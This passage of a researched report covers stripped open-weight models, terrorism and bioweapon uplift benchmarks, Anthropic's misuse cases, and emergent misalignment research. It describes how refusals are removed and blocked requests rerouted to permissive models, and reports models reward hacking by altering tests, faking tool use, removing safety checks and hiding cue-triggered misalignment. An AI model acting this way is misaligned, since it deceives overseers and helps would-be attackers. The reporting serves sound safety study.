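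The charge of censorship is strongest when a refusal protects a government or a company's image. The second most liked model on Lin and colleagues' list is a version of DeepSeek's R1 that an American company altered to discuss subjects the Chinese government censors. Few people outside China would call discussing those subjects a safety problem. But common methods of removing refusals affect requests for malware as well as questions about Tiananmen Square, and the case for answering such questions doesn't justify helping with malware.

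The complaint about concentrated power is harder to dismiss, since private companies write the rules and users have no vote on them. Uncensoring a model only partly solves this. By 10a Labs' figures, roughly three-quarters of the uncensored models descend from models made by four companies: Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. Those companies still choose what their models learn, and they can stop publishing weights at any time.

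General chat and sexual role-play are the most common uses in both the makers' descriptions and the lists of applications. This doesn't indicate widespread crime, but the available evidence also doesn't support the claim that research accounts for most of the demand.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Transformer, an AI news site, that the benefits of models stripped of their safeguards don't outweigh the risks, and that their makers lose control of them on release. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that such models help professionals investigate weaknesses and that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. But he argues in Stokel-Walker's article that giving everybody finished models is different, because it also reaches people who would never have removed the safeguards on their own.

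Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how to remove refusals, says he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to let users adapt a model to their needs without removing nearly all of its limits.

### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face does not ban models just because their safeguards have been removed. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, as well as all sexual material involving minors. According to ConductAtlas' record of the rules, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, people must also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can remove files and suspend accounts, and it judges models outside the listed categories case by case.

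How the policy applies therefore depends largely on what "designed to" means. Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a breach, whereas Stokel-Walker notes that a model without safeguards wasn't necessarily designed for an attack. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive cyber operations. Other models that the same person had stripped of safeguards stayed up, as did models from other people advertised for the same purpose. Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September, did not answer questions about why it treated the models differently. If it removed the model because of its name, the uploader could get round the rule by choosing a name that doesn't mention attacks.

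Hugging Face has relied largely on complaints to enforce its rules. Lin and colleagues report that it reviews models when users flag them, and that only 17% of the uncensored models they found carried its "not for all audiences" label. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says in its guide *Hugging Face* that the platform also has files scanned for malicious code. These scans can't be used to predict what a model will write.

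Models are also harder to moderate than posts. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain that an AI system can both contain objectionable material and be an open-ended tool, so a moderator can't judge it just by looking at it. Hugging Face acknowledges in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that openness reduces control over risk, but defends it as a way to decentralise power. NPR reported that the developer of the removal program is working to keep it available in case sites like Hugging Face take stripped models down.

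## Help with terrorism and biological weapons: what the answers add

Uplift is especially hard to measure for terrorism because researchers can't ask volunteers to attempt an attack. Instead, they have mostly graded what models write. For biology, they have also watched novices work in a laboratory.

### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism is a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, with support from the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, according to DW. On 1 July 2026 it published a pilot benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) that deals only with terrorist and extremist misuse. AI companies underrepresent terrorism and concentrate on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and on hacking, according to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology.

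The pilot covered 27 models, four of them closed and 23 open-weight, including two that were stripped. The testers asked, in English, about 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Each question got one answer, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. In each question, the user said they wanted to cause harm, gave no reason, or claimed to be a researcher. This produced nearly 2,500 graded answers, or roughly 90 per model.

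Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that about a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content anyway. A crude test that checks only for words of refusal would count these answers as safe.

The models complied 17% of the time when users stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when users presented the same request as research. Tech Against Terrorism treats this as a flaw, and it is one, because anyone can claim to be a researcher. But some people who claim this are telling the truth, and a model that ignored stated purposes would have to refuse them too. Some of the gap is therefore unavoidable if models are to help real researchers.

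Refusals also varied by topic. The models refused about 80% of questions on explosives but only about a third of those on edged weapons or acquiring firearms. Developers seem to have trained their models to refuse the best-known dangerous questions. The low refusal rate probably matters less for knives, because a knife attack takes little technical knowledge.

The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Even without them, at least 28% of the remaining answers would still give usable help, assuming every model answered the same number of questions.

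### Open against closed, and the second run

Tech Against Terrorism reports that whether a model was open or closed did not determine how safe it was. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The two stripped models and two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Four closed models are too few to support much of a comparison, but a larger second run, published on 9 October 2026, supported the same conclusion. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that open-weight and closed models scored similarly.

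The table compares the pilot with the second run. The second run's figures come from LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* and UA.News' *Test finds dangerous responses in 132 of 134 AI models*.

| | Pilot, July 2026 | Second run, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 27 | 162 tested, 134 ranked |
| Scope | 26 kinds of misuse | 627 questions |
| Helped a user who stated a harmful purpose | 17% | under 2% |
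| Helped a user who claimed to be a researcher | 42% | 16.9% |
| Stripped models | two, which complied with 89% and 100% | 13, all of which failed |

The questions and the set of models had changed by October, so the lower rates don't show that models improved in three months. The effect of the stated purpose appears in both runs.

Headlines about the second run gave the failure rate as either "three in five" or "132 of 134", both based on the same results. Of the 134 models, 81 failed because they scored below 90 out of 100 or gave at least one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. The higher figure also counts 51 models that gave some useful advice without failing outright. Only two models, both from Anthropic, passed. A model can fail because of one bad answer in 627, even if it refuses everything else. That standard is reasonable for mass murder, but the failure rates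 reveal little about what a typical answer contains.

Both runs compared open and closed models mostly as their developers had released them. Openness matters after release, when other people can change the weights. According to CBS News, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 on the benchmark, and a stripped version of it scored about 3. When a tester claimed to be a terrorist planning a vehicle attack, the original declined. The stripped version answered "I'm glad you're giving me advance notice!" and then listed 18 points. The cheerful opening suggests that the model had little grasp of the subject. Its score shows only that it answered. CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism itself acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't test whether anybody could use the advice.

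### Is the information online anyway?

In the pilot, Tech Against Terrorism tried to answer the common objection that a would-be attacker could find the same material with a search engine. For each question, a program ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time. Graders then judged how much the model's answer added to those results. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, they also judged the answer's accuracy.

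Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer on such weapons or on explosives that went beyond publicly available information. Nine of them gave technically accurate content that somebody could act on, including on explosives. These results are better evidence than a compliance rate or the demonstration to House members.

The comparison is still between two pieces of text, and it doesn't test whether anyone could obtain materials, assemble them and avoid being caught. A model would add more for a real attacker who searched less well than the program, and less for one who already owned a manual or knew someone with experience. Each model also had several chances, and one answer was enough to put it among the 15.

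The grading is another weak point, because the launch statement doesn't explain who or what graded the answers or how often two graders would agree. Results can vary widely with the requests and the graders, as two of the Llama studies showed for cyberattacks. Each model also gave only about 90 answers, three or four per kind of misuse. A rate of one third across 90 answers has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way, so models with similar scores could easily change order if the test were repeated.

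Tech Against Terrorism paid for the pilot itself and has an interest in the result. It offers to help developers build its list of misuses into their testing, and its director, Adam Hadley, also runs an AI company. But it says it does not want a ban on open models, even though its figures might seem to support one. It would rather act on the sites that distribute models and on how developers test them.

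Hadley's main reply to the search-engine objection is that, even without rare information, a long conversation could correct a mistake, settle a doubt and make an isolated person feel that somebody takes the plan seriously. He thinks people who raise the objection imagine a single paragraph that enables someone to build a bomb. His argument is close to Samuel Hunter's worry about the "bubbly persona" of some stripped models. It is plausible, but the pilot can't test it because every exchange ended after one answer.

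Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI can make terrorists more efficient but does not transform terrorism. Terrorists have tended to choose tools that are cheap, simple, easy to get and easy to adapt. Many of the predicted uses of AI rest on worst-case reasoning, with few observed examples. Hadley agrees with most of this but argues that a stripped model on a private computer is itself cheap, simple and adaptable, and that no company can see what its owner asks.

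He is right about the privacy. But the strongest stripped models need expensive hardware, so an attacker can't easily get one that is both cheap and capable. A commercial chatbot is simpler to use than either a cheap stripped model or a strong one. Faster planning might still let more people get as far as an attempt, but that is a smaller claim than saying AI gives terrorists abilities they lacked.

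### More than 30 real cases

Finding out whether compliance predicts attacks requires records of what attackers did. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths.

The tracker shows that some people who plan violence consult AI, but it doesn't show that AI caused the 70 deaths it lists. The count includes any death linked to a case in which AI assisted, even if the attacker would have managed just as well without it. Determining whether AI made a difference would require knowing what the model told each attacker, what the attacker already knew and which parts of the advice they used.

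The published totals also don't separate stripped models from ordinary ones, and the best-known cases involve ordinary ones. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The suspect in the Florida State University shooting allegedly used ChatGPT too. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* reports that Montreal police arrested a teenager in August 2026 and allege that he used AI in the possible planning of a school attack. Most details remain secret.

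Court cases don't show that attackers avoid stripped models, because misuse of a company's service is easier to detect and far more people use ChatGPT. The cases also come months or years after the conduct they describe, and many of the stripped models now in circulation did not exist at the time.

The October report gives the clearest example of an extremist using a stripped model. A self-described National Socialist removed a model's safeguards, gave it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes. LBC reports that this chatbot answered questions about explosives and toxins and praised a named terrorist. The press accounts don't identify the buyers or describe what they did afterwards. CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no other evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models. Given the tracker, that finding must apply only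 to the models in the test, or to the stripped ones among them. At the time, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards.

GNET cites findings that the Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted the use of AI for propaganda, attack planning and explosives. This shows that extremist groups are interested in the technology, but not that it has worked for them.

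### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct evidence on uplift comes from a biology study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a real laboratory in Massachusetts, where they worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy.

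An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The people who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). By this measure the models did not help, but with so few successes, the true effect could have been large in either direction.

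The other results weakly suggest a small benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though chance could explain a gap of that size. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI may therefore have slightly reduced success, but an effect above about 2.6 times is unlikely.

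Records of the participants' activity help explain the modest result. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, and novices had no way to recognize these errors. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

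The companies' models ran without safety classifiers, the external filters that can block questions about biology. Hong and colleagues don't report removing the models' trained refusals, but these were unlikely to interfere much with ordinary laboratory work on a harmless virus. Safeguards are therefore an unlikely explanation for why most participants failed.

The trial has serious limits, and several of them mean that it can't rule out danger:

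- The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.
- Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A real attacker would have to find both, and would have to join the separate steps into one project, so the trial was easier than reality.
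- Novices worked alone. Trained biologists can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, and may gain more from it.
- The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

The trial's advisory board included a representative from each of two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers). The researchers consulted both funders on aspects of the design, but neither had authority over it. The researchers also registered the main outcome in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

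### Anthropic's tests without safeguards

Anthropic has tested newer models, with more expert users but without laboratory work. Many of the biological and chemical tests in its June 2026 system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos 5 used a helpful-only version of the model. Even this version sometimes considered refusing or did less than it could, though Anthropic thinks this happened too rarely to affect its conclusions.

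Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, though it admits that this is hard to know for certain. For new kinds of weapon, it judges that the model can't replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need. It calls this judgement "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models, and thinks the model could materially improve such a team's chances.

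In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. The group with the model did better, but the control group was very small. In a biological trial, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. They reported the least uplift in acquiring and producing an agent, the stages that depend most on materials and manual skill. Every plan had at least one critical gap.

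A defensive exercise gave the strongest sign of expert-level help. Six biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design protection for rice against an imagined engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But every team had the model, so the comparison with unaided work relies on the graders' estimates.

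Anthropic could not check whether any of the biological designs would work. Its testers also found arithmetic errors, over-optimistic plans and invented data, which the model stated as confidently as figures it had looked up. Similar mistakes held back the novices in the laboratory trial, but an expert can catch many of them.

These results are more consistent with those of Hong and colleagues than they first appear, because Anthropic mostly measured the quality of written plans made by trained people using a 2026 model, while the laboratory trial measured what beginners could do in practice with older ones. A model could have become much better at helping trained people plan without helping beginners much in the laboratory. Only another laboratory trial with newer models, preferably one that includes trained biologists, could show whether this has happened. In September Anthropic reached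 the same two judgements about the next version, Mythos 5.1, and held them "with some uncertainty". In an outside review, MCNAIR noted that the newest automated test behind the judgement on new weapons dated from May.

Very few people have unrestricted access to Mythos 5. The figures would apply to the public only if someone stole the weights or an open-weight model became equally capable, which is why OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made more dangerous before releasing the model.

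### Misuse of Claude by working biologists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Most such research can also help develop vaccines or medicines, and Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders can't check its interpretation of the cases.

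In one case, a platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude sent Claude requests for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. An external filter blocked the requests. The platform's developer then set it up to use other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. In another case, a researcher planned work on bird flu that could adapt the virus to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic describes their help as mainly clerical.

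The other three cases met little resistance. The far stronger Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. It helped because the proposal was about weakening a virus. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins mostly without being blocked, because Anthropic's filters are mainly meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

The cases are better evidence of demand for this kind of help than of danger, and Anthropic says they don't show an imminent threat. Refusing helped in one case, where a filter kept the bird flu researcher on weak models, but the chikungunya platform looked for a model that would answer, and a stripped model could fill that role. These scientists used false identities and resellers to reach Claude, which suggests that they cared more about a model's capability than its willingness to answer. But Anthropic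 sees only its own users, so it can't tell how many others have settled for a downloaded model.

Anthropic said that it had disrupted every operation in the report, according to *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026). But according to the report itself, the chikungunya platform's operator was back within days of the ban. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times that only trusted researchers should have access to AI tools this capable in biology (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026). Anthropic has begun to vet Mythos 5 users in this way, which is possible only because the model is closed.

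## Emergent misalignment: models that turn harmful after narrow training

A stripped model gives harmful help when asked, but in 2025 researchers described models that gave harmful answers nobody had asked for. After being trained on one narrow kind of bad work, such as faulty computer code, these models gave cruel or dangerous answers to everyday questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against people's interests or its developer's intentions, and "emergent" here means roughly that nobody expected the behavior. Unlike GPT-4chan, these models produced text very different from their fine-tuning examples.

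### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first made the experiment public in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. On new programming tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as one would expect.

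The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. Unexpectedly, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Some answers praised Nazi ideas or claimed that AI should enslave humans. Others recommended serious crimes to users who mentioned a bad marriage, or dangerous activities to users who said they were bored.

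The rate rose to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and an open-weight Qwen coding model showed the effect most strongly of the models in the original study.

Emergent misalignment can occur without training on code. Betley and colleagues also instructed a model to be "evil" and had it continue lists of numbers, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the lists without that instruction. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, mainly when the questions were formatted like the training examples. Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad advice about medicine, money and extreme sports.

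### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues trained three other kinds of model for comparison. The first was trained on secure code written for the same requests, and it did not become misaligned. This rules out fine-tuning in general, and training on code in particular, as the cause.

For the second model, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. This model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, so the flawed code alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause misalignment. They suggest that the apparent intention matters, since hiding a flaw in a stranger's program looks malicious, unlike giving a teacher flawed code on request.

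The third model was trained only to accept harmful requests, and it did so without becoming broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, while giving harmful answers to harmless ones. Emergent misalignment is therefore not just a loss of refusals, since the model that refused least did not behave worst. Losing refusals also couldn't explain a vicious reply to someone who says they are bored, because that message contains nothing to refuse.

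A later replication supports this distinction. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, but saw little sign of misalignment when they tested it on a standard set of harmful requests.

The result from the teaching control has proved less robust. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching examples, then put the usual questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without the message. For GPT-4o, the rate with the message was only 0.3%, and for GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code, it was near zero with or without the message. Stating a good reason for the flawed code therefore reduces the misalignment but, in some models, doesn't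 eliminate it.

Emergent misalignment also appears in models that never had safety training, so safety training isn't the cause. Betley and colleagues found it in a Qwen base model, although that model answered everything in code and some of its answers were hard to classify. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports it in a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, at about the same level as in the ordinary version.

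Even before any narrow training, that helpful-only model sometimes volunteered harm as well as accepting harmful requests. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI rated 7% of its answers as misaligned. In about half of those, a user had asked how to handle a problem in their life and the model recommended suicide. The researchers think this behavior spread from its training, which had included answering requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions. They don't know whether other helpful-only models do the same. It was an internal model, but the finding gives some support to the worry that a model without refusals could harm a vulnerable person who never asked for anything dangerous.

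### A villainous character inside the model

The best-known explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it reads, including villains, and that narrow training on bad work makes it more likely to act like the villains.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. The researchers used a second neural network to break these down into about 2.1 million patterns, or features, many of which correspond to something a person can name. They picked the 1,000 features that had become most active after training on bad advice, then turned each one up or down to see whether the model's behavior changed.

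Ten features had a strong effect. The strongest responds to speech by morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made misaligned versions behave better. Its activity correctly distinguished all the misaligned models they tested from the others. Several other features concern sarcasm and satire, including mock advice on what not to do.

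Cruder evidence comes from a reasoning model that OpenAI rewarded for bad answers. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". These remarks may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but they fit the explanation.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activates those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the characters come from the original training text, not the fine-tuning.

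### Why the lesson spreads beyond the task

Finding the villain doesn't explain why a model becomes villainous in general when it could learn only to write bad code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied this question in 2025 using small models, which take little compute to study. According to Wang and colleagues, the team produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. A tiny addition to one part of the weights was enough to cause the misalignment.

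In follow-up work, Soligo and colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If so, models learn the general disposition first because it is the simpler way to fit the examples. OpenAI's experiments also suggest this, since rewarding bad answers in one field made models broadly misaligned even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. The two explanations are compatible, because strengthening a character that the model already has may take a smaller change than learning a rule that applies only to code.

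Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute much of this. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 test questions were to the training examples. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training examples tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They conclude that the effect is ordinary generalisation, in which training affects behaviour in similar cases more than in dissimilar ones.

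Experiments on a model trained on bad medical advice also challenge an earlier claim that misaligned models share one internal direction, a pattern of activations that can be removed to restore good behavior. Removing the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%. The features of misalignment therefore differ with the training data, at least between insecure code and bad medical advice.

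Their case against a general evil character is less convincing. They told unaltered models to act evil and found, on average, almost no link between distance and harmfulness, which suggests that such a character behaves differently from a fine-tuned model. But the four models differed widely. In Olmo, the link was as strong under the evil instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65), while in another model it was clearly reversed. An evil character that appears mostly in familiar settings would also produce the pattern they found. Their results count against a character that is always present, but they don't rule out one that appears only with certain wording.

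*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment without fine-tuning. The researchers put harmful financial or sports advice into the prompt and then asked unrelated questions. When the advice appeared as examples of answers to follow, about 27% of the new answers were misaligned. When the same text appeared as a document, the automated grader found no misaligned answers. This fits the original suggestion that the content matters less than whose behavior it seems to represent.

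### How easily more training reverses it

Wang and colleagues found the effect easy to undo. They further trained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code lowered its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of unrelated but correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors remained slightly more common than before the insecure-code training.

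Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery, after only 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They tested one model, so this doesn't overturn OpenAI's result, but it is a reason not to assume that 120 examples will be enough in general.

More seriously, a repair can hide the behavior so that the usual questions no longer reveal it. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after training them on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, or on the code first and the conversations afterwards. They asked the eight questions as usual, and again with a cue from the training, such as an instruction to write the answer inside a piece of code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, with the teaching experiment for comparison.

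| Model and training | Usual wording | With a cue from the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code in the mix | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code in the mix | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code in the mix | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code in the mix | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 helpful examples | near zero | 0.41% |
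| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing 10% ordinary conversation into the training data made GPT-4o look almost normal, but a quarter of its answers were still misaligned when the cue was present. Training on good examples afterwards left only about one bad answer in 250, even with the cue.

The cue for misaligned answers can be a harmless topic, such as fish. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

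### Models that learned to cheat

Reward hacking is a more realistic route to emergent misalignment in commercial chatbots, since developers would be unlikely to train them deliberately on code with hidden security flaws. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward during training without doing the task. For example, a coding model might alter the tests that check its program so that any program passes.

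OpenAI researchers studied two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, one of which cheated about 80% of the time by the end of training. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but they had become more likely to pretend they had used tools they didn't have and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a goal.

Late in 2025, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, reported broader misalignment from cheating. The experiment matters because it used the kind of training that goes into Anthropic's own products. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment persisted in some contexts after Anthropic had trained a model further to behave well in conversation. OpenAI's milder result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two companies used different models and tests.

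Anthropic substantially reduced the problem with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that it no longer looks like misconduct. The logic is the same as in the teaching control, and the method has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be a "malicious, evil assistant", which should account for the bad code. The model then behaved well with no instruction, but misbehaved when told to be "maximally truth-seeking". The weakness was smaller, but still present, when a model learned from answers it had written itself, which is probably closer to how Anthropic trained its model.

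### How much depends on the questions and the grader

Most of the figures come from an AI model that grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. According to *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence limit excludes gibberish, but both limits are arbitrary. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which regrading the same answers with another model, or with different limits, substantially changed the misalignment rates.

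With only eight questions, a single question that happens to provoke a model can shift the overall result. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions with one answer each, so one misjudged answer adds 1.4 percentage points to the result. Its researchers treat a model as dangerous only above 6%.

Automated graders agree with people reasonably well on clear cases. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* had human reviewers check 320 answers. The grader had flagged 85% of the answers the reviewers considered misaligned, and the reviewers agreed with 93% of its flags. Agreement was weaker when Li and colleagues asked for a judgement of degree, with a correlation of about 0.6 between human and automated scores on 200 answers. A difference between 0% and 20% is therefore reliable, but a difference between 15% and 20% in two separate studies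 may mean nothing.

Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, with 3,202 items on eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. For each model, they left out items that resembled its training data and checked whether the model had simply become less competent. The study covered eight open-weight models and 13 sets of training examples. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts had misbehavior rates near zero, so the basic contrast with the controls extends well beyond the original eight questions. But models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. The researchers trained each model only once on each set, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

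### Ordinary fine-tuning and models in public use

The Llama studies found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, but emergent misalignment seems much harder to cause by accident. Most experiments used bad examples written by another AI model, often thousands of them with no good examples mixed in. Wang and colleagues trained the ordinary GPT-4o on material written by people, including insecure code from real projects and wrong answers to maths problems. After they excluded versions that had become incoherent, under 1% of the remaining models' answers were misaligned.

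The form of the training data also affects misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. Whether a company's flawed data made a model misaligned would therefore depend on the data's form as well as its quantity.

These findings are only partly reassuring. Wang and colleagues asked the usual questions, which can miss misbehavior that depends on a cue, and real training data is nearly always a mixture of good and bad. Examining the model's internals may give earlier warning. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the "toxic persona" feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the questions. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can make this check, but customers of a company's fine-tuning service normally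 can't, because they lack access to the activations.

The evidence closest to a public product comes from inside companies, in Anthropic's training experiment and OpenAI's helpful-only model. Betley and colleagues caution that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Grok's antisemitic posts closely resembled the answers in these experiments, but xAI blamed Grok's instructions rather than its training. Showing that a public chatbot had become misaligned in this way would require comparing the model before and after the training in question, which usually only its developer can do.

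## gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance: testing and limiting an open model before release

Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to do most of its safety work before release. It can test how dangerous other people could make the model and try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. OpenAI relied mainly on testing for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. That month, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported on models they had trained on text with very little about biological threats.

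### Testing the model an attacker would make

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that these refusal rates describe the model as released, but a determined attacker would retrain it first. They therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI kept these versions private.

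The imagined attacker was an expert in machine learning with at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. Wallace and colleagues left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level of that ability and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

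According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked two questions before the release:

- Could attackers retrain the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking?
- Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

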